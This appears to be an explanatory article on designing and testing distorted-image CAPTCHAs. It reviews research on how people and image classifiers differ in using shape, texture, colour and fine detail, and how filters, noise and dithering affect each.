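# Image distortions that people can see through and machine classifiers cannot: how they are made, measured and tested for CAPTCHAs

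## What an image CAPTCHA asks of people and of classifiers

Some edits to a photograph leave the object in it obvious to people but make an image classifier (a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of labels) lose confidence or give the wrong label. Websites can use such edits in CAPTCHAs, which are automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Sites put a CAPTCHA in front of a sign-up form or a poll to keep out bots, programs that fill in such forms in bulk. An image CAPTCHA shows pictures and asks what is in them, and it works only as long as people answer better than programs do.

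CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined it in their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA* as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current programs cannot. Websites already needed such tests. In November 1999, Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. Each of the two schools finished with over 21,000 votes, while no other reached 1,000. Nobody can prove that a test is beyond all software, since the human brain is itself a mechanism that passes it. The 2003 definition therefore follows cryptography in assuming that a problem is hard if researchers have failed to solve it, and requires that any program that passes the test has solved such a problem. The test is "public" in that an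 attacker may know exactly how it works, and only the random choices behind each puzzle stay secret.

Most early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, but programs became able to read them. By 2003 a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about four times in five. Ten years later Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest puzzles of reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. Shet (2014), writing for Google in *Are you a robot?*, acknowledged that distorted text alone was no longer a dependable test and presented a puzzle in which the user taps every picture that matches a clue, such as cats or turkeys. von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004), in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, had already described a picture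 test called PIX, which showed six photographs of one kind of object and asked what the object was. They noted that if the picture collection is public, a program can look up each photograph and find its label, so they proposed distorting the photographs at random before showing them. That distortion only had to prevent a program from finding the matching file, whereas distortion now has to prevent a classifier from recognizing the object.

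### From pixels to a label

To a program, a picture is a grid of pixels, each of them three numbers for red, green and blue. A classifier runs these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for every label on its list. Raw scores can be any size, negative included. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

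Here $z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$ and $p_i$ is its share, which researchers call the classifier's confidence in that label. *Softmax Regression*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has an example with three labels, whose raw scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Raising $e$ to each of these powers gives 2.718, 9.025 and 1.350, which sum to 13.093. Dividing each by the sum gives confidences of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the classifier's answer is chicken.

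If an edit to the picture lowers the chicken score to 1.2 without changing the other two scores, chicken's share falls to 0.45 and the answer is still chicken. If the edit lowers the score to 0.8 instead, cat leads chicken by 0.43 to 0.35 and the answer changes to cat. A distortion can therefore reduce a classifier's confidence without causing an error, so readers need to check which of the two a writer means by saying that a distortion "confuses" a classifier.

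A classifier can also give high confidence to a label when the object isn't in the image. Softmax divides a fixed total of 1.0 among the labels on the list, so if the only labels are cat, chicken and dog, a photograph of a teapot would still have the full 1.0 divided among them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators relabel 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, the collection with 1,000 categories that researchers usually use to compare classifiers. The annotators found no correct label on the list for 4.3% of the photographs.

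An attacker can also use a classifier's confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues' system read 96.03% of house numbers in street photographs correctly. When they discarded its least confident answers, under 5% of the total, it got 98% of the rest right. If a site lets a solver (any program that tries to pass a CAPTCHA) ask for a fresh puzzle, the solver can likewise skip pictures on which its best label has a low share.

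The usual measure of a classifier's accuracy on a set of pictures is Acc@k, the proportion of pictures for which the true label is among the classifier's k highest-scoring labels. Acc@1 counts only first choices, while Acc@5 accepts the true label anywhere in the first five. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) laid half-transparent circles over about 10,000 small photographs. The Acc@1 of one large classifier fell from 93% to under 8%, but its Acc@5 fell from 99% to about 28%. This difference matters when a puzzle offers only a few answers, because the solver needs the right label to outrank only those answers and can ignore all other labels.

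### The models a solver can use

Different kinds of models compute scores from pixels in different ways. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the responses do too. Pooling steps then condense neighbouring responses into single numbers, so later layers draw on larger and larger regions.

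A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention lets each patch use information from every other patch, from the first layer on. This design doesn't favour near patches over distant ones, so the model has to learn from its training pictures which patches belong together.

Vision-language models learn from images together with text. Models in the style of OpenAI's CLIP have one network for images and another for text, trained to place a photograph and its caption close together in a shared space of numbers. To classify a photograph, the program picks the label whose text is closest to it. Other vision-language models attach a vision network to a large language model and answer in sentences. Vision-language models overlap with the other two categories, which are defined by architecture rather than training,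 because the image network in a CLIP-style model can be a convolutional network or a transformer.

The measured effect of a distortion can depend heavily on which model is tested. Jabary and colleagues used photographs that every model they compared had labelled correctly. They found that half-transparent diamonds lowered the Acc@1 of ResNet, a convolutional network, by 69 points, but that of a vision transformer by only 7. With circles, the losses were 60 and 49 points. Testing diamonds on the ResNet alone would therefore have badly overstated how well they work against classifiers in general.

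Models that answer in sentences are harder to grade because they give no score for each label, so researchers have to decide which answers count as correct. Kisel and colleagues compared three procedures: letting the model describe the picture freely and having a program match the description to the nearest label, asking it to pick from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and asking it to pick from four. Picking from four produced the highest accuracy, but even then accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were labels that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Errors in ImageNet's labels also exaggerated the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the conventional classifier EVA-02. GPT-4o scored 76.4% and EVA-02 90.1% on the original labels, compared with 82.4% and 90.0% on the corrected ones, so label errors accounted for over 40% of the original gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no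 longer among the leading models, so its score is a low estimate of what a solver can achieve today.

In the same relabelling, almost 38% of the photographs showed objects from more than one category. A person can give a good name for such a picture and still fail the puzzle because the answer key has a different one.

### Two conditions at once

A useful distortion lets people name the object quickly but stops a classifier from naming it. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) calls these conditions usability and security. Either is easy to meet alone. For example, Animal-PIX, an early CAPTCHA, showed a distorted animal and offered twenty names. If a black square covered a whole photograph of a horse, neither people nor a classifier could do better than guessing, which is right about one time in twenty. If the photograph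 were left undistorted, people would name the horse at once, and so would any decent classifier. A CAPTCHA needs a human-machine gap, the difference between people's accuracy and a model's accuracy on the same distorted images, and in both these cases that gap is close to zero.

Even a distortion that sharply lowers classifier accuracy therefore still has to be tested on people. Jabary and colleagues did not do this. They used a weighted average of four computed similarity measures to estimate how much of each picture survived, and they call for a detailed human evaluation. Their masks look easy enough to see past, but without human answers, we can't tell from their figures whether a mask is good or just hides part of the picture, as a black square would.

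Designers also cannot assume that people score 100%. In the user study *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), people solved reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles with 81% accuracy and took 15 to 26 seconds. On hCaptcha, a rival service, their accuracy was 81.4% at the easy setting and 70.6% at the hard one, so some of the added difficulty fell on people. Average accuracy also doesn't show which people a test excludes. Colour-blind people, for example, may fail a test that depends on telling colours apart, as von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) holds that everyone above a certain age, not just most people, must be able to pass, whatever their language or culture.

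Even a modest gap between people and programs can be useful if a site sets more than one puzzle. If people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and a program passes it 10% of the time, then requiring two correct answers out of three independent attempts lets people through 97.2% of the time and the program 2.8%. If the rates are 80% and 60%, the same rule yields 89.6% and 64.8%, a gap only slightly wider than with a single puzzle. The 2003 paper proves that repetition can widen any positive gap as far as one likes, but the number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so half the gap takes about four times as many puzzles. Few visitors will solve that many when each takes 15 seconds or more. Where programs already do better than people, as the 2023 user study suggests for reCAPTCHA's pictures (85% for a published bot), repetition works against people more than bots.

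### Distortions that need not hide

Much of the research on misleading classifiers requires changes that people cannot see, but the changes in a CAPTCHA can be visible. In a classic adversarial example, someone adds faint noise, computed from the model's own gradients, to a photograph of a panda. A person notices no change, but the model labels the result a gibbon. The noise has to be invisible because the attacker wants nobody to suspect the picture. Visitors solving a CAPTCHA will accept a lattice of shapes over a bus as long as they can still easily recognize the bus. Jabary and colleagues started by observing that hCaptcha already overlays its pictures in this way. They argue that hidden noise tends to fool only the model for which it was computed, while a CAPTCHA has to withstand many different solvers. Xu and colleagues report that large changes people can tolerate are also harder for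 a solver to remove than imperceptible ones, and that a designer can more easily find ones that work.

A CAPTCHA can change an image visibly, but not every visible change is suitable, and the kind of distortion seems to matter more than its strength. *Blessing in Disguise* (2019) tested how well 77 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could read distorted characters. Their accuracy fell steadily as ordinary random noise grew stronger. Noise designed to fool text-recognition software reduced the software's accuracy far more than the workers'.

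Unlike in the classic setting, the site has the disadvantage of moving first. It publishes its distorted pictures, and the attacker can collect, study and train on them before answering. Goodfellow and colleagues had millions of reCAPTCHA images to train on when they reached 99.8% accuracy. A distortion that works only because no model has been trained on it relies on the kind of secrecy that the 2003 definition rules out.

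Building an image CAPTCHA, or checking a claim to have built one, starts with deciding which visual information to keep for people and which to withhold from automated solvers. The designer then makes the distortion and tests people and classifiers on the same pictures. If people do better, the next step is to test the distortion against solvers that filter the image, retrain on examples of the distortion or switch to a larger model. The designer needs these results to judge whether the remaining gap is wide enough, and people answer quickly enough, for the CAPTCHA to be used against bots on a website.

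## Choosing which visual information to keep and which to destroy

A photograph of a bus contains several cues to what it shows, such as its outline, the pattern on its surfaces, its colour and the road beneath it. In an ordinary photograph, these cues all point to the same label, so a person and a classifier can both answer "bus" while using different cues. A CAPTCHA designer wants to destroy the cues that classifiers rely on and people don't need. Finding them requires experiments that separate the cues.

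### Shape against texture

Most such experiments compare shape with texture. Shape is the layout of an object's contours, from the whole object (global shape) down to a single part, such as a wheel or ear (local shape). Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They took photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and repainted each with the surface of something else, using a technique called style transfer. One of the 1,280 resulting cue-conflict images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that no answer was right or wrong. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet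 classified the same images. The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the outline and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the surface. Answers that match neither drop out.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. One likely reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show how an object's parts fit together. It still reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture doesn't make a preference for texture inevitable, since a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random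 paintings reached a shape bias of 81%.

Later work has considerably weakened the long-standing summary of this result, "networks see texture, people see shape", which would make texture the obvious thing to destroy. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The texture also carried colours and bits of outline. And people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background texture directly. Masking it out raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did, without any change to the networks.

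Another weakness of the score is that it is a ratio, so a model that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same 0.8 as one that names them in 80% and 20%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such low rates in practice. When convolutional networks could choose from every ImageNet label, they named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble, and often disagreed about which texture they were looking at.

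Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict test with one that uses separate pictures, some with only shape and some with only texture, and scored each model by how high it ranked the true label. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones, which is effectively no preference. Cue-conflict images test which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, while the new pictures test how well it recognizes an object from one cue alone. A CAPTCHA that strips texture from a photograph leaves a solver with only shape, so 0.49 is the more relevant score for a designer. It is also less encouraging, because it suggests that ResNet-50 does about as well with shape alone as with texture alone.

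### How the preference has changed in newer models

Newer models favor shape more than older ones do, even on the old images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% in vision-language models that had to pick a label from a list. Rewording the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. On the cleaner pictures of Kim and colleagues, the image networks of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels) all showed a statistically significant preference for shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers it examined can separate an object from its background by shape, several of them equally well with randomized textures.

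The highest shape-bias scores come from changing how networks are trained. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*) trained networks on pictures that began blurred, grey and low in contrast and became clearer during training, roughly as a child's vision does. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with 0.34 for the same network with ordinary training. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on normal photographs (65.0% compared with 63.0%). Someone building a CAPTCHA solver could therefore get much of the increase in shape bias without losing accuracy.

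A model with a high shape bias may still recognize shapes poorly. Lu and colleagues also tested models on scenes whose contents together form the outline of an object, such as a teapot made out of a city. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which has a high shape bias on cue-conflict images, identified the hidden shape only 14% of the time. GPT-4o identified it 15% of the time, and the best network with child-like training reached 36%.

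Reducing images to silhouettes lowers the accuracy of vision-language models in some tests but not others. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 models on white silhouettes against black. On 100 ImageNet categories, the average accuracy of 16 open models fell from 41% with full photographs to 6% with silhouettes, but on thin objects it barely changed, from 47.5% to 46.5%. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 49%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 27%. Baranwal and colleagues attribute the losses to a dependence on texture, but silhouettes also remove colour and every contour inside the object, and they shrank the pictures to at most 200 pixels. They ran no matched test on people, and their only human figure is that dedicated fans name about 70% of the first generation of characters and almost none of the later ones. Stronger models have also appeared since,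 so these results suggest where to look for a gap between people and models but don't establish one.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy an observer keeps when an image loses one cue, which is closer to what a CAPTCHA designer needs to know. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and edited them in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys global shape. Using a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but spares strong edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and 12 neural networks classified the same pictures.

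Local shape mattered most for both people and models. People kept 76% of their original accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, while a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 28%. The other edits reduced accuracy much less. With texture reduced, people kept 98% and the ResNet-50 kept 80%. Without colour, people kept nearly all of their accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 92%.

Removing colour looks of little use to a CAPTCHA designer, because it didn't hurt people's performance but hardly hurt the classifiers' either. Removing texture looks a bit more promising, and texture may matter more than the experiment suggests, because the smoothing filter left about half of the measurable texture in place. Burgert and colleagues may also have helped the networks by mostly choosing photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

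The more serious problem is how much the gap depends on the model. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, more than double what the older ResNet-50 kept. CLIP's image network kept 76% after the shuffle, 95% with texture reduced and 98% without colour, within about three points of people on every edit. Removing any one of these cues would have separated people from a basic ResNet-50, but it hardly separates them from CLIP, which dates from 2021.

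### Coarse detail, fine detail and background

A picture can also be divided by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across it. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry coarse detail, such as the difference between a dark animal and a bright field, and rapid waves carry fine detail, such as whiskers. Blurring removes the rapid waves.

As Lu and colleagues increasingly blurred pictures of objects and faces, people's accuracy declined gradually, while an ordinary ResNet-50's dropped sharply. A network with child-like training stayed close to human accuracy. When they trained networks with only one part of the child-like schedule, blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41. Removing weak waves of every frequency, to imitate an infant's poor sensitivity to contrast, raised it to 0.73. Their explanation is that strong coarse waves carry an object's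 structure, whereas weak ones carry mostly surface pattern. If that is right, a designer who wants to keep images recognisable to people should consider how strong a wave is as well as how fine.

However, people don't strictly need the coarse waves. Geirhos and colleagues also tested drawings that kept only the edges of each object, which leaves almost nothing but abrupt changes in brightness. People recognized them far better than the four networks did. Part of that gap may exist because the networks had trained only on photographs. Someone building a CAPTCHA solver can remove that handicap by including line drawings in its training data.

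Backgrounds can help or hurt recognition, depending on whether they fit the object. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday things at odd angles and in odd places, such as a kitchen item on a bed. Convolutional networks that correctly name about 70% of ImageNet photographs get roughly 30% right on ObjectNet. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), 25 people viewed 600 ObjectNet pictures for 200 milliseconds each, chose among ten categories and were right 92% of the time. They beat all the convolutional networks tested, but the evidence pointed to no difference between them and CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022. Both people and models did better when the object was isolated from its surroundings. A misleading background therefore makes recognition harder for visitors too, and a solver can avoid much of its effect by first finding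 the object and cropping the picture.

### How much outline people need

If people rely on shape, a designer might delete part of an object's outline and leave people to fill in the gap, but whether they can depends on which part is deleted. Irving Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people recognize an object from a few simple volumes, such as cylinders and wedges, and the way they join. People would recognize a cup, for example, by its bowl and handle and how they are attached. Corners and the notches where parts meet reveal which volumes are present.

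Biederman tested this on line drawings with pieces of contour missing. When the gaps fell in the middle of smooth lines, people could mentally continue the lines and name the object. Recognition mostly failed when the gaps removed the corners and notches and the remaining lines no longer pointed to where these had been, and error rates were still very high when people had five seconds to look.

In a related experiment, Biederman removed equal amounts of contour from either the corners or the middles of lines. When 65% of the contour was missing and people saw the image for 100 milliseconds, their error rate was 54% with the corners removed and 31% with the middles removed. With less deletion or more time, the location made little difference. Website visitors have several seconds to look, so light deletion should have little effect on their accuracy wherever it falls, but a designer who deletes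 heavily has to keep the corners.

Shimon Ullman and colleagues found a sharper limit in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016). They started with photographs of things like a horse, a ship and an eye, and repeatedly made them about 20% smaller by cropping from one corner or lowering the resolution. At each step they asked new people what the picture showed, because anyone who had seen a larger version would already know. Over 14,000 people took part online. The process stopped at minimal recognizable images, which are patches that most people could still name, but not reliably after any further reduction.

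On average, the share of people who recognized a patch dropped by 71 percentage points between a minimal image and its slightly smaller version, although the two look nearly the same. The computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested dropped by only 14 points. The comparison was not fair, because human answers had determined how far each patch was reduced. Christina Funke, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neural network has a similarly steep drop when the experimenter searches for the network's own minimal patches.

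As features are removed from a picture, human accuracy can stay high through many deletions and then drop sharply at the next one. The point where it drops differs from picture to picture, so a fixed rule such as "delete half the outline" will leave some pictures easy and others unrecognizable. A designer needs to test each picture on people, or at least stop deleting well before accuracy is likely to drop. The same caution applies to Mooney images, which reduce a picture to black and white patches.

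A badly chosen edit can make an image harder for people than for a program. In a 2006 paper, *A CAPTCHA Based on the Human Visual Systems Masking Characteristics*, Ferzli, Bazzi and Karam added strong random noise to a picture of a single diagonal edge. People could no longer see the edge, but a standard line-detection algorithm still found it and its direction, because the algorithm adds up faint evidence along every possible line. An outline that people can no longer see should count as destroyed for them, even if software can recover it.

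### Features that predict the label but break easily

Shape, texture and colour are all things that people can see and describe. Classifiers also use patterns that people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave these a definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Suppose there are only two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any calculation that turns a picture $x$ into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

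$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after someone has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful because it predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but it fails this second test because a tiny edit can reverse it. This distinction is separate from the one between shape and texture. A leopard's spots, for example, are texture, but they survive any change too small to see.

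Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that classifiers learn from non-robust features. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the training labels were unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed, the network must have learned from non-robust features.

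In a harder version, every dog image had the same wrong label, every cat image had another, and so on, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

Non-robust features are a good target because people don't depend on them, so destroying or reversing them makes the image barely harder for visitors to recognize. This is also why noise computed from a model can work so well. But such an edit leaves the robust features intact, and a solver that has learned to use those can still name the object the way a person does.

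### Shuffled blocks and scrambled pixels

Much more extreme edits test how little visual information people and machines need. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) shuffled photographs from ten ImageNet categories in several ways and trained three networks separately on each type of shuffle. Thirty-two people recruited online chose among the same ten categories after 11 practice pictures.

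When Malik and colleagues cut 320-by-320-pixel photographs into blocks and rearranged them, people were right every time with blocks at least 80 pixels wide. Their accuracy fell to 53% with 40-pixel blocks and 33% with 20-pixel blocks. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs shuffled the same way got 87% and 85% at those two sizes, close to the 86% it reached on intact photographs.

This is nearly the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found with blocks of a similar pixel size, where people kept most of their accuracy and a standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy. The studies used different photographs and categories, but the results most likely differ because Malik's networks were trained on over 9,000 shuffled pictures and Burgert's were trained on none. Block shuffling is therefore a poor basis for a CAPTCHA, since an attacker can make a network more accurate than people with a little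 training on shuffled pictures.

Moving every pixel to a random place turns the picture into coloured noise. People scored 13% on these images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories, while the trained ResNet-50 scored 47%. The shuffle preserves only the mix of colours, so the network achieved this score from colour alone. In another edit, which unrolled each colour channel into a single long row of numbers, people scored 11% and the ResNet-50 scored 76%.

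People did outperform the classifiers on one type of scramble. Malik and colleagues divided photographs into 64 irregular regions that follow boundaries in the picture, then shuffled each pixel within its region with a probability of one half. The regions stay in place, so the contours largely survive while the surfaces become grainy. People scored 99% and the ResNet-50 76%, even though it had trained on this edit. With 16 regions and every pixel shuffled, people scored 74% and the ResNet-50 58%. Another network, VOneResNet-50, scored under 5% on these pictures, but this is worse than guessing and looks more like failed training than a strong defence.

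The human scores come from only three photographs per condition, the same three for everyone, so one unusual photograph could change a score by many points. A network tested on those three could only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the network figures above come from the full test set of 3,925 photographs. The study is better evidence for the general pattern, that people do well when object boundaries stay in place and badly when they don't, than for any single figure.

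### The cues compared

The percentages below for layout, parts, texture and colour come from Burgert and colleagues. They show how much of their original accuracy people and models kept after each edit, so a high figure means the observer hardly needed the cue. "ResNet-50" refers to the version with standard training.

| Cue | How much people need it | How much classifiers have leaned on it | Edit that removes or weakens it |
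|---|---|---|---|
| Overall layout (global shape) | Little, if large pieces survive: 97% kept | ResNet-50 kept 83%, CLIP 96% | Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid |
| Parts and their contours (local shape) | More than any other cue tested: 76% kept; corners matter most under heavy deletion | ResNet-50 kept 28%, CLIP 76%; training on shuffled blocks can remove the loss | Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid; deleting corners |
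| Texture | Very little: 98% kept | ResNet-50 kept 80%, CLIP 95% | Smoothing that spares edges; scrambling pixels within regions |
| Colour | Almost none: nearly 100% kept | ResNet-50 kept 92%, CLIP 98%; a network trained on scrambled pixels can use colour alone | Greyscale |
| Fine detail | Accuracy falls gradually as blur increases | An ordinary ResNet-50 falls sharply; one with child-like training stays close to people | Blurring |
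| Coarse detail | Not essential: people recognize edge drawings | Older ImageNet networks did much worse than people on edge drawings | Keeping only the edges |
| Background | Not essential: isolating the object helps people | Odd settings and angles cut older networks' accuracy by more than half; isolating the object helps | Cropping or replacing the background |
| Non-robust features | None that people notice | Enough for 63% accuracy on ten classes | Small noise computed from a model |

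## Degrading an image while its outlines stay visible

People lose far more accuracy when an edit breaks up an object's parts than when it removes texture or colour. A simple approach for a CAPTCHA is therefore edge-preserving degradation, which spoils a photograph's colours, surfaces and fine detail but leaves the outlines visible.

An edge is a place where brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. Suppose a photograph shows a bright wall beside a dark door. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the wall has a brightness of 200 and the door 100, so the edge between them has a height of 100. A person can still find the door after any of the common edits at moderate strength, but the edits affect that edge differently.

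### Noise, blur and smoothing that spares edges

Noise adds a random number to every pixel. Its strength setting is the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of those numbers. With a standard deviation of 40, the difference between two neighbouring pixels on either side of the door's edge is still 100 on average, but it varies from place to place by about 57, because both pixels are noisy. The edge hasn't moved, so a program can recover it by averaging. Averaging 25 pixels on each side reduces the variation to about 11. This is why the line detector that Ferzli and colleagues tested could still find an edge that people no longer saw.

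Another kind of noise turns scattered pixels black or white. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes most of this noise. If one pixel of the wall turns black, eight of the nine values in the 3 by 3 square around it are still 200, so the filter changes the pixel back to 200. Datta (2009), in *Semantics and Aesthetics Inference for Image Search*, points out that only very large amounts of such noise survive this filter, and that much noise also makes the picture hard for people to recognize.

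Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The strength setting is the width of the area averaged, so the same setting damages a small picture more than a large one. Blur removes fine texture, but it also turns the door's edge into a ramp. A Gaussian blur two pixels wide reduces the largest step between neighbouring pixels from 100 to about 20, and one four pixels wide reduces it to about 10.

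A bilateral filter, which Carlo Tomasi and Roberto Manduchi introduced in 1998, smooths surfaces without flattening strong edges. It also averages neighbours, but a neighbour counts for less if its brightness is very different:

$$I'(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,I(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-(I(p)-I(q))^2/2\sigma_r^2}$$

Here $I(p)$ is the brightness of the pixel being filtered, $I(q)$ is the brightness of a neighbour, and $d$ is the distance between the two pixels. The setting $\sigma_s$ controls how far the filter reaches across the picture, as in ordinary blur, and $\sigma_r$ controls how large a difference in brightness it will average over.

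With $\sigma_r$ at 25, the second factor is 0.92 for a neighbour that differs by 10, such as a slightly uneven patch of paint on the same wall. For a neighbour that differs by 100, such as a pixel of the door, it is 0.0003. Door pixels therefore contribute almost nothing to the new values of the wall pixels, so the edge stays sharp while the paint becomes smooth. If the designer raises $\sigma_r$ to 100, the factor for door pixels rises to 0.61 and the edge begins to blur.

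The filter preserves edges based only on their contrast, so it treats outlines and markings alike. It erases the contour of a grey cat on a grey sofa but keeps a zebra's stripes. This kind of smoothing also has a modest effect on newer models. The edge-preserving filter that Burgert and colleagues used reduced CLIP's accuracy only slightly more than it reduced people's.

### Fewer colours and dithering

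Colour reduction limits a picture to a small palette, and the number of colours left sets the strength of the distortion. One common method, k-means clustering, starts with a guess at the palette and assigns every pixel to the closest colour in it. It then changes each colour to the average of the pixels assigned to it and repeats both steps until the palette stops changing.

When an image is reduced to a small palette, a wall and a door stay distinct as long as they end up with different colours, but two objects of similar colour can merge into one patch. Smooth shading also breaks into bands. If a sky brightens gradually from 100 to 200 and the palette contains only 100, 150 and 200, the sky gets two false edges, each a brightness jump of 50, but people still recognize it easily.

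Dithering also uses a small palette, but it imitates other colours by mixing dots of the available ones, like the pictures in an old newspaper. The Floyd-Steinberg method goes through the pixels row by row and gives each one the closest available colour. It spreads the difference between the old and new colours over neighbours it hasn't reached yet: 7/16 to the pixel on the right, 5/16 to the one below, 3/16 to the one below left and 1/16 to the one below right.

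Suppose the palette contains only black and white. The first pixel of the door, with a brightness of 100, becomes black, which leaves an error of 100. The pixel on its right receives 7/16 of that error, rises from 100 to 144 and becomes white. Across the door, about 39% of the pixels become white, compared with 78% on the wall. A person at a normal distance sees two shades of grey with a clear border between them. A program that compares neighbouring pixels detects brightness jumps of 255 all over the picture, which make the door's own edge hard to pick out.

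Datta notes that a program can undo ordinary dithering by averaging, because the average brightness of the dots is still close to the original. He therefore divided each picture into regions and dithered each with its own randomly chosen colours. A plain wall can then contain several mixtures of dots, with false borders between them. If no mixture of a region's colours gives the original shade, averaging won't restore it.

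In Datta's comparison, noise and dithering interfere with programs that detect edges, while colour reduction, changes in brightness and slight cropping do not. An edit can therefore hide outlines from software but leave them clear to people.

### IMAGINATION: testing distortions against image search

In *IMAGINATION* (Image Generation for Internet Authentication), Datta, Li and Wang (2005) proposed choosing distortions by how well they defeat the programs an attacker would use. Researchers had already suggested distorting CAPTCHA pictures, but according to Datta, nobody had measured which distortions work.

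The attacker in their design has a copy of every original photograph with its label. As with PIX, the attacker's program only has to match a distorted picture to its original.

In *Image-based CAPTCHA generation system*, a patent filed in 2007, Wang, Datta and Li (2011) compare distortions using a matching program that computes the distance between a distorted picture and every original. The attacker can learn in advance the range in which the distance between a distorted picture and its own original usually falls, and can then discard every photograph outside that range. If a share $s$ of the wrong photographs falls inside the range, about $sN$ of the $N$ photographs remain, and a guess among them is right about once in $sN$ tries.

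With 1,050 photographs, a share of 1% leaves the attacker about 10 candidates to choose from, and a share of 80% leaves about 840. A good distortion therefore makes the right original look no closer than most of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that single edits did not fool the matching program, so they tried 11 combinations of edits on 300 photographs and kept four of the combinations.

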